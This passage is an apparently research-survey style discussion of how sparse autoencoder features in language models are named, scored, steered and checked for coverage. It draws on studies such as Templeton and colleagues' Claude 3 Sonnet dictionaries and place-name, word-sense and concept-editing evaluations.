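Researchers score a description by testing how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages. In the older method, called simulation, a language model reads the description and guesses the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on few passages, many of them chosen because the feature is very active there.

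In detection, the scoring model reads the description and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage, instead of guessing how strongly. Paulo and colleagues' main comparisons used 100 passages on which the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it was not.

Suppose the scorer marks 80 of the 100 active passages and 10 of the 100 inactive ones as active. Recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and precision is 80/90, or about 0.89. The scorer is right on 170 of the 200 passages, or 85%.

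This precision depends on the even mix of passages. A typical feature is active on less than one passage in 10,000, so in a million ordinary passages it would be active on at most 100. The same scorer would correctly flag at most 80 of these, but it would also wrongly flag 10% of the rest, or about 100,000 passages. Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged passages would be correct. A good detection score therefore shows that a description separates the feature's texts from a random selection of others, but not that one could use the description to find those texts in a large collection.

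Randomly chosen inactive passages are also easy to reject. The description "bridges" would score well for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since few random passages mention any bridge. Only passages about other bridges would show that the description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues list the choice of inactive passages as something to improve.

A related method, fuzzing, checks individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the right ones are marked. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so using both gives more information than using either alone. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

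Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human judgement by having people rate 81 descriptions against about 700 passages on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automatic scores are therefore a reasonable way to sort millions of features, but they match human ratings too loosely to settle whether any particular name is right.

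A description can also predict a feature's activity well and still fail to identify the feature, because it fits many others too. Jordan F. (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that people had labelled by hand. Of these, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Singling out one of the 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The average label supplied 70% of that, and the missing 2.9 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Some of this sharing is harmless, since the "plural nouns" features came from 18 layers and a model may represent plurals in each of them. Within a single dictionary, however, a shared label probably means that the labeller stopped before finding what distinguishes the features.

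### Features with a clearer effect than cause

Some features are hard to describe by the texts that activate them but easy to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

For such features they introduced intervention scoring. The model writes one continuation normally and another while the researchers boost the feature. A second model then estimates how probable the description is after reading each text:

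$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description}\mid\text{boosted text})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{description}\mid\text{normal text})\right].$$

If the description is "words about reputation" and the boosted texts are full of such words, $S$ is high. A very strong boost could force the model to repeat a single word, which would make almost any feature easy to describe. Values of $S$ can therefore be compared fairly only when the boosts change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

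Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a poor score on one kind of test is only weak evidence that a feature has no meaning. The GPT-2 feature labelled "references to specific streets" may be an example, since it may serve partly to complete words.

### Strong and weak activations of the bridge feature

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues measured specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, grade texts on a scale from 0 to 3:

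- 0: the feature's description is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: the description fits the text only vaguely, or fits a part far from the active token.
- 2: the description is loosely related to the active token, or fits the words near it.
- 3: the description cleanly fits the active token.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports grades for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, chosen because their meaning was easy to state. Texts that strongly activated a feature fitted its description well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Grades fell as activations became weaker. At low strengths, the bridge feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere, and the transport infrastructure feature responded to repair instructions about which through-holes to use for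 a part.

A common objection is that a feature's name describes only the text that activates it most strongly. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and one critic concluded from the published plot for the Golden Gate Bridge feature that the median text on which it is active has nothing to do with the bridge, by the researchers' own scale. The results of Paulo and colleagues support this objection, since descriptions based on the most strongly activating passages quickly lost accuracy on passages with weaker activations.

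The reply is that activations should count in proportion to their strength, because the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by the strength of its activation. Suppose a feature has 900 activations of strength 0.1 on assorted texts and 100 of strength 5 on texts about the bridge. Only 10% of the activations are on texts about the bridge, but they make up 85% of the total strength (500 of 590). Templeton and colleagues add that setting very weak activations to zero improves specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

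This is a good defence of the claim that the model has a direction for the bridge. It is less useful to someone who uses the dictionary to search text, because activation alone is a poor sign that a passage mentions the bridge. For that use, the feature's name should come with an activation threshold.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or a weak activation may indicate a related idea. Interference from overlapping directions could produce false signals, and the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly. The description could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths. These explanations have different consequences for the name, and the grades alone are not enough to tell which ones apply.

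The scale also doesn't measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature responds when the concept is present. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to produce. A feature may also represent something narrower than its name, or miss cases that a narrower feature responds to instead. The bridge feature passed the team's basic check on Wikipedia's opening sentences about the bridge, which is about the easiest test possible.

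### Steering

Steering tests the other half of the hypothesis, the feature's effect on the output. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times the highest strength it had reached on ordinary text, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the transport infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers had named both features only from the texts that activate them, so steering could have shown the names to be wrong.

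Still, setting a feature to ten times its maximum activation puts the model far from its normal state. The experiment shows how a very strong push along the feature's direction changes the output, but it gives no information about the many weak activations in the objection above.

The experiments on code are more informative because each program has a correct output. With the code error feature at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times its maximum, the model ignored a misspelled variable and gave the output the program would have produced without the error. With the feature for functions that add numbers at five times its maximum, the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answered 3. The features' effects are therefore quite specific, although a feature's strength is never negative in normal use.

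### Word forms and word senses

The passages that activate a feature most strongly often share a word, which makes it easy to confuse a response to the word with a response to its meaning. If a feature responds to "bank" in ten passages about loans, someone might label it "finance" even though it would respond just as strongly to the bank of a river.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how common this is. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the sense of every word. For each word they compared a feature's strength in sentences with sense A and in sentences with sense B:

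$$d=\frac{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average strengths and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. They called a feature sense-blind for a word if it fired for both senses and $d$ was below 0.5. For example, a feature with an average strength of 2.2 on financial banks and 2.0 on river banks, with a standard deviation of 1, has a $d$ of 0.2 and is sense-blind for "bank".

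The collision rate is the share of a word's active features that are sense-blind. Ait Hou and Hwa measured it in two sets of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one with about 32,000 features per layer and the other with about 128,000.

| Layer | 32k: active features per word | 32k: collision rate | 128k: active features per word | 128k: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 31.5 | 32.6% |
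| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 26.4 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 20.0 | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 15.2 | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 15.2 | 25.9% |

A dictionary four times as large had a higher rate in four of the five layers, so adding features did not separate the senses. A dictionary of 65,000 features on Pythia-410M had similar rates, from 19% to 36%.

Neuronpedia's automatic label for feature 5132 in layer 8 of the smaller set is misleading. The label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the feature fires on 47.5% of all the test inputs and is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell".

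A feature that treats "foot" and "church" alike can't be tracking the spelling of either, so Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion that features like this one encode the form of a word seems too strong. The feature is more likely to respond to something that many sentences share. More generally, the test counts any feature unrelated to the difference between the senses, such as one for plural nouns, as sense-blind if it is active often enough. The collision rates therefore probably overstate how many features stand for a word regardless of its meaning, but they do show that about a quarter of the features active on an ambiguous word don't help tell which sense is meant.

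The study used common nouns and verbs, but place names have the same problem. New York State has a Liverpool, New Jersey has a Verona, and Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo. Place features can be checked independently against a map, though, because a feature for a region should respond to the names of places that are close together.

### Comparing place features with a map

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, made this comparison with 20,343 place names: 6,294 in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy, and 4,090 in New York and three neighbouring states. They gave each name to the open model Mistral-7B with its country, province or state to make clear which place they meant. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt.

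Their measure was spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. House prices have it, since expensive streets tend to adjoin other expensive streets, while house numbers that end in 7 do not. The usual statistic is Moran's $I$:

$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of places, $x_i$ is the value at place $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average value. In the simplest version, the weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if places $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Each pair of neighbours adds to the sum if their values are on the same side of the average, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides.

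If a feature has strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 for four successive towns along a road, every town differs from the average by 0.5. Two of the three neighbouring pairs have equal strengths and one pair differs, so Moran's $I$ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If the strengths are 1, 0, 1 and 0, all three pairs differ and $I$ is −1. For thousands of places with values in random order, $I$ is close to 0.

Among the model's own neurons, 1,841 of the 12,288 in three layers had a statistically significant $I$ of at least 0.3. Many of them mixed regions. One had high values for New York State and Northern Ireland, and its values rose steadily from northern to southern Italy.

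De Sabbata and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer and ran the same test on the features, of which 67 passed. One was active on places in Wales, but those prompts included the word "Wales", so it may be a feature for the word. A feature for southern Italy is better evidence that a feature can represent a place, because the prompts named only the provinces and the model had to link them to a larger region. Another feature was active on large cities, including New York, London and Milan. A fourth was active on the areas around both Venice and Liverpool. The researchers considered the two cities' history as ports as an explanation, but Genoa, which has a similar history, did not activate the feature.

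Only about 154 features were ever active for a place name, and 67 of them, over 40%, were spatial. Spatial patterns are therefore common among the features that respond to place names at all. De Sabbata and colleagues take the small share of spatial features in the full set, 0.2%, as a sign that the model spreads geographical information thinly, but 99.53% of that set was zero for every place name.

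The dead features are a more serious problem. The TopK autoencoder allowed up to 2,048 active features per input, but only about 154 features were ever active, so the limit had no effect on the finished autoencoder. The result therefore does not show much about what a properly sparse dictionary would find. The group also trained the autoencoder only on the place names they used for the test. A dictionary trained on ordinary text might divide up geography quite differently.

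The prompts also create some of the pattern. Towns in one province are close together and their prompts contain the same province name, so a model with no geographic information could still produce similar activations for them. A fairer baseline would keep the prompts and swap the province names on the map. The southern Italy feature would probably not form a single region on such a map, but a feature for one province would still look just as spatial.

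A map comparison can show that a feature responds to location, but not whether the model uses the feature to answer questions about places. For this reason, a later paper by De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026), describes evidence from sparse autoencoders as only preliminary. It turns to activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. The paper reports copying activations from prompts that described a British town as "near the city of" another place into prompts that gave a distance in miles. The strongest effects came early in the model, at the end of the number, so the patching may have disrupted the model's arithmetic more than its processing of geography.

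### Changing a city's country but not its continent

Researchers can apply the same copying method to dictionary features. If a group of features holds the model's knowledge of which country a city is in, then giving these features the values they have for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan. If the group holds only that knowledge, the model should still place Toronto in North America. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether an edit can change one fact about a thing without changing related facts about it.

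*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tried this with four public dictionaries. Because GPT-2 small answers few geography questions correctly, each prompt included five worked examples, and the test used only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model got right. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 ordered pairs. A training procedure then chose which features to copy so that the country would change but the continent would not.

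They compared the dictionaries with choosing among the model's ordinary neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the labelled examples to learn the best directions for the task. The score is the average of the percentage of cases where the country changed as intended and the percentage where the continent stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 50, because the continent would always stay the same and the country would hardly ever change.

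| Method | Country changed, layer 1 | Continent kept, layer 1 | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI dictionary | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom dictionary | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo dictionary, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo dictionary, end-to-end with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

The best dictionary, the TopK design of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, did about as well as the neurons. Both edits nearly always changed the country, but about half the time they also changed the continent, because they replaced so much. The neuron edit copied 89% of the neurons in layer 1, which comes close to replacing Toronto with Tokyo altogether. The edit with the OpenAI dictionary copied about 70% of the active features.

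The high DAS score is mainly useful for interpreting the other scores, because it shows that GPT-2 small has separate directions for country and continent, and the dictionaries could have had features along them. A dictionary can therefore have a feature that responds specifically to Canada without providing a way to change the model's stored fact that Toronto is in Canada.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dictionaries, because DAS had labels for this task while the autoencoders had to reconstruct activations from all kinds of text. The reconstructions also lose some of the model's knowledge before any feature is edited. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activations with reconstructions, the model kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities' countries with the OpenAI dictionary but only 56% with Bloom's. Part of the low scores therefore comes from poor reconstruction rather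 than from features that mix up the two concepts. The sample is also small, at 40 cities.

Two benchmarks from 2025 extend the test. *SAEBench* adds the language spoken in a city, so a good edit should change the country given for Paris to Japan but leave its language as French. It also covers the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates, and selects the 500 entities that the model answers most accurately about. Like the original study of GPT-2, it uses reconstructed activations, so reconstruction errors still lower a dictionary's score. *MIB* also tests country, continent and language, but takes half of its replacement values from random Wikipedia sentences that mention the city, which makes it harder to succeed with features tied to one form of question. Overall, as in GPT-2 small, DAS performed best and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

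A 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, discussed in a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, found a similar gap when steering which language the model answers in. Steering with the difference between average activations in two languages scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance. The same calculation with dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole difference.

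### A ladder of evidence for names

These tests support a name to very different degrees. Lamsiyah and colleagues arrange the evidence in grades, separately for what a feature responds to and for its role in the model:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name describes what activates the feature | It fits selected examples | It predicts activity on new texts, with and without the concept | It also holds up on hard negatives and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
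| The feature has a certain role in the model | Features are active together, or the output changes in an experiment without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | The effect survives changes of meaning in the input, controls for reconstruction error, and tests for other pathways |

Hard negatives are texts that resemble examples of a concept but don't contain it. For the Golden Gate Bridge, these would be texts about Golden Gate Park or the Brooklyn Bridge. For milkvetches (genus *Astragalus*), they would include texts that use the architectural term "astragal".

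To control for reconstruction error, one keeps the original activation and adds only the change in the feature. If $z_i$ is the feature's normal strength, $z_i'$ the new one and $d_i$ its direction, the edited activation is

$$x'=x+(z_i'-z_i)\,d_i.$$

Setting $z_i'$ equal to $z_i$ leaves the model exactly as it was, so any effect comes from the edit. Another control is to push the activation equally far in an unrelated direction, which shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Researchers should also apply the naming procedure to randomised dictionaries, since these can score nearly as well as trained ones on some common measures.

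Most public labels, such as "references to specific streets", have had only the lowest level of testing. The Golden Gate Bridge label has more support, from about 1,000 graded activations, texts in several languages and a steering experiment, though the experiment used an extreme steering strength.

The names of the code features have some of the best evidence, because Templeton and colleagues tested the features on close counterexamples, such as a typo in English prose and a function that multiplies instead of adding. Such tests are easier to build for code, where one can state exactly what counts as addition, but they are also possible for places. One could test the Belgium feature on texts about waffles in the Netherlands, Dutch speakers in Suriname, or another country that went 500 days without a government.

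## Checking dictionaries against lists of known concepts

Even a well-tested name describes only one feature. To find out how complete a dictionary is, researchers have to start with an existing list of concepts, such as the chemical elements, and look for a feature for each entry. The dictionary's coverage of that list is the share of entries that have a dedicated feature.

Templeton and colleagues ran such a test on the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in 2024, and their results are still the main evidence of this kind for language models.

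### The London boroughs

To test for a concept, the researchers used a short prompt that ended in it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what activates each one. A person read the five descriptions and judged whether any of them identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

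A small difference in wording can decide whether a description counts as a hit. One that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman would not count, while one that said "especially" Richard Feynman would count, but only just.

In this test, about 60% of London's 32 boroughs had a feature in the 34M dictionary. That is about 19 boroughs, leaving about 13 with no feature that the test could find. The group had first checked that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs, and for many areas it could also name tens of streets. Without that check, the missing boroughs might have been ones the model had never learned.

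### Frequency and the threshold rule

To find out which concepts get a feature, Templeton and colleagues ran the test on four longer lists of 100 to 200 entries each: elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and included both frequent and rare ones. They estimated frequency by counting how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the dictionaries' training text.

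Nearly every element that people mention often had a feature, but those they rarely or never mention did not. The other lists showed the same pattern, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency of mention at which features began to appear was similar for all four lists, so how often people write about a concept apparently matters much more than whether it is a metal or a vegetable.

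That frequency follows a simple rule. If a dictionary has $N$ live features, a concept has an even chance of its own feature when its name makes up slightly less than one in $N$ tokens of the training text. Dead features don't count toward $N$, which makes a large difference for the biggest dictionary:

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live | One over the number of live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
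| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The 34M dictionary is 32 times as large as the 1M dictionary, but it covers concepts only about 11 times as rare. With fewer dead features, a dictionary of the same nominal size would presumably have covered even rarer concepts.

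The rule gives a probability rather than a sharp cut-off. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency $f$ by $N$, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The common curve looks like a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of frequency. In general form, such a curve is

$$P(\text{feature})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a\,(\log(fN)-b)}},$$

where $a$ sets the steepness and $b$ the midpoint, which here is slightly below zero. A concept with $fN$ well above 1 almost certainly has a feature, one with $fN$ well below 1 almost certainly does not, and near 1 the outcome is close to a coin toss.

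Templeton and colleagues speculate that this pattern comes from Zipf's law, which says that the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary kept the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. This explains why the threshold halves when the number of live features doubles, but not why it is so close to one over that number. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats the same pattern more formally, as the problem of dividing a fixed number of features among concepts of different frequencies.

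### A city, a borough and a street

To illustrate the rule, assume that the name of a large city makes up one in 100,000 tokens, the name of a London borough one in 10 million, and the name of a particular street one in a billion. These frequencies are round numbers, not measurements. The table gives $fN$ for each dictionary.

| Concept | Assumed frequency | 1M | 4M | 34M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 27 | 117 |
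| Borough | 1 in 10 million | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| Street | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The city should have a feature in all three dictionaries. The borough would probably lack one in the two smaller dictionaries and have a slightly better than even chance of having one in the largest. That would agree with the 60% result but not confirm the rule, because the borough's frequency is a guess.

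Training a dictionary large enough to include the street is impractical. It would need about a billion live features, 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If 65% of features were still dead, its nominal size would have to be almost 3 billion. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder needs a certain number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so training this dictionary on a single layer would take about 85 × 85, or roughly 7,000, times as much compute as the 34M dictionary.

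Chris Olah of Anthropic reached a similar figure in a different way in the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the company's series of informal research notes. The largest dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He thought that features below some frequency might be practically impossible to find without a far more efficient method.

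### How to read a hit or a miss

Olah's estimate and the calculation for the street both assume that each concept the model represents has its own direction, which may not be true. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together specify New York City. In principle, five on-or-off features could distinguish all 32 London boroughs, since 2⁵ = 32.

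If the model stores boroughs in this way, the dictionary may already hold all the information about the 13 missing boroughs, and even a dictionary with a billion features would not find directions for them, because those directions do not exist. The completeness test cannot distinguish this case from a real gap. Distinguishing them requires a probe, a classifier trained with labels, which can show whether the borough can still be identified from the model's activation.

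The test can also miss a feature that exists. It keeps only the five strongest features on the last token, so a borough feature in sixth place would count as absent. In the Kobe Bryant example, the California feature helped the model find the right answer even though 96 others were stronger over the prompt. The right feature should rank much higher when the prompt ends in the name itself, but some borough names have several words or are shared with other places. A feature for Kensington and Chelsea could be strongest before the last token. Camden is also a city in New Jersey, and Richmond is also the capital of Virginia.

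The check can also overcount the concepts found. The person judging a hit reads a language model's description of the feature, and that description may fit only the feature's strongest activations. The criterion is also lenient, because a feature for part of a concept counts as a hit.

A study in the July 2024 notes shows how much a hit can hide. It measured sensitivity, which is how often a feature fires when its concept is present. For each of the four features that the 2024 report had examined most closely, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant the feature's concept was to each snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely in these 20 million tokens to give a result, which left brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions.

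The feature named after the concept did not fire at all on most of the snippets rated 9 or 10. For example, the brain science feature missed a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through a scar, the transport feature missed a question about tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attraction feature missed a commentary on Angkor Wat. Other features fired on some of the missed snippets. One fired close to the word "brain", often where the brain science feature did not, and one for the history of tourist attractions fired on every top-rated snippet about tourist attractions.

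The researchers concluded that several features together may represent a broad topic, although even several features did not account for every clear case. A hit in the completeness test therefore means only that some feature prefers the concept, not that the feature can find it in text. This gap may be smaller for a borough or an element, because these have definite names and brain science does not.

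### Limits of the four lists

The concepts on the four lists were chosen to be easy cases. A one-word name with a single common meaning is simple to look up in a text collection, but most streets, species and people don't have one. Even on these lists, Templeton and colleagues note a problem with "lead", because the search also counts the verb. This makes the metal seem far more common than it is, so if it had no feature, it would look like an exception to the rule that common concepts tend to have features.

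The search for a name between two spaces also misses names next to a comma or a full stop, as well as chemical symbols, translations and descriptions. This hardly affects the comparison between dictionaries, because they all have the same error, but it does affect the exact frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having its own feature. If half of all mentions are next to punctuation, the true frequencies are twice the measured ones, and this threshold is near two divided by the number of live features. The threshold's inverse proportionality to the number of live features is therefore more reliable than the constant in the rule.

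All of the results also come from the middle layer of one model. A borough without a feature there could have one in another layer. The common curve is based on three values of $N$, one for each dictionary, that span a factor of about 11. Extending it to a billion features means extrapolating to 85 times the largest value.

### Changing the training text

The frequency study does not show whether a concept's frequency matters in the model's training text or in the dictionaries'. The two texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The model may have only a faint direction for a rare element, or the direction may be clear but the autoencoder saw too few examples to learn it. Training the autoencoder on different text while keeping the model fixed can separate these explanations.

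The September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an informal attempt to fill a gap in the 34M dictionary, which had few features specific to one hazardous topic in biology. The closest features covered dangerous and illegal materials in general. After the researchers added synthetic text on the topic to the autoencoder's training data, the features most useful for recognising harmful prompts became noticeably more specific. The model had not changed, so its activations must already have contained the finer distinctions. The note gives examples rather than a count, and features learned from synthetic text could partly reflect how that text was written.

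In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) began with a public dictionary of 16,384 features for the open model Gemma 2B and a small sample of physics papers, about 9,200 tokens. They used the sample and a search program to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a general web collection. They then trained one copy of the dictionary further on this text alone and, for comparison, another copy on the whole web collection.

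At equal sparsity, the specialised dictionary's reconstructions, used in place of the real activations, let the model predict physics text better. Searching by the meaning of passages worked better than matching words, particularly on physics questions in a different format from the papers.

To see whether the dictionary had gained rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each feature's direction boosts most, then checked what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This suggests that it gained rare concepts, but it does not measure coverage in the way the borough test does. The lists have room for 163,840 entries in total, so a token can appear on one without having its own feature, and many tokens are only fragments of words.

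They also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a concept that appears in one passage out of thousands barely affects an average. The tilted loss gives more weight to the worst cases:

$$\tilde{L}=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\,t L_i}\right).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples, and $t$ is the tilt. Four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average loss of 2. Their tilted loss is about 3.7 with $t=1$ and about 4.9 with $t=10$, which is almost the loss of the worst example. An autoencoder trained this way therefore has to reduce its loss on the fourth example to lower the tilted loss substantially.

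A higher tilt increased the share of rare tokens on the lists and made features broader, so that each was active on more text. This helps detect rare material, and the descriptions of these features predicted their activity better than the descriptions of features from ordinary training did. Broad features are less clearly useful for a catalogue, because a feature that responds to several rare concepts is not dedicated to any of them.

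The researchers also tested the dictionaries on a classifier that told professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers switched off the features most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the group with the worst results, for example male nurses. Accuracy was 76.0% with the general dictionary and 88.5% with one specialised on similar biographies. When they retrained the classifier after the edit, the gap almost disappeared (89.0% and 89.5%). The specialised features were useful, but gender is not a rare concept, so the result doesn't show how many rare concepts the dictionary gained.

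Further training on a narrow subject can also make a dictionary worse at representing general text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) retrained a whole dictionary for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B on United Nations debates in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. The variance it explained rose to 85% in debates but fell from about 72% to 52% in general text.

An alternative is to leave the old dictionary unchanged and train a second autoencoder, with 1,024 features, to predict the first one's error on the new subject. The two reconstructions are then added together. Explained variance rose from 57% to 72% on chemistry text and from 46% to 73% on Russian text, while results on general text changed by less than 1%. The new features were also less similar to the old ones than features added by other methods of extending a dictionary.

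Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction, not how many concepts had a feature. They added only 1,024 features for all of Russian, so much of the gain probably comes from common patterns in the language. The chemistry dictionary would be a good place to repeat the test on elements, because the same model could be compared with and without the extra features.

### Coverage counts since 2024

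No comparable count for a language model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but several recent papers have similar names or methods.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes lists of up to 16,000 concepts for testing dictionaries. Its sample entries are labels of the dictionaries' own features, such as one for the word "from", so a list compiled this way can't help find concepts that a dictionary lacks. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses "feature coverage" for the reverse question of which features a set of texts activates.

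*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) starts from an independent list of concepts. Each entry pairs a word with its role in the sentence, such as "actor" as the subject or "see" as the verb. The score is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. As one would expect, ordinary TopK dictionaries scored lower than dictionaries trained with the list as a guide. The paper does not convert the scores into a share of concepts covered.

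The closest counts concern other kinds of model, and they show two weaknesses in how the 2024 test defined a hit. One is that it required a single feature to match each concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for image models with attributes that people had marked in pictures, and allowed several features to match one attribute. Its procedure picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the pictures on which that feature fires, and repeats this on the rest until the match no longer improves.

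Suppose 100 pictures show a striped belly. One feature fires on 60 of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.75. Another fires on 30 of the remaining 40 and on nothing else, and the two together have an F1 of 0.95. A test that allows only one feature per concept would score this concept at 0.75 and understate how well the dictionary represents it.

Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries get better matches even when untrained, because there are more features to choose from. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. This problem affects the 2024 test less, because it considered five candidates per concept regardless of dictionary size.

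It had no baseline, however, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why one is needed. The paper counts how many of 159 reference classes are matched by a feature in dictionaries for AlphaEarth, a model that represents places on Earth as vectors. A feature matches a class if it ranks a random place inside the class above a random place outside it at least 60% of the time, or below it at least 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the threshold is low. The dictionaries matched 111 to 146 classes, or 70% to 92%. The model's own coordinates, without any dictionary, matched 151.

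Without a comparison, 92% coverage would have looked impressive. The 60% figure for London boroughs has no such comparison, because nobody has reported how many boroughs the same test would find among Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons. Researchers could now count boroughs among both the features and the neurons of an open model. The largest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million features. If the threshold rule holds there too, they should have features for about half of the concepts that appear once in a million tokens. Most London boroughs would then be missing, unless their names are much more common than one in 10 million tokens.

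## Whether repeated training finds the same concepts

If a model has a definite set of concepts, dictionaries trained separately on its activations should contain roughly the same features. Coverage figures depend on whether they do. The 34M dictionary had features for 60% of London boroughs, but it came from a single training run, and a second run with the same settings might have gained some boroughs and lost others.

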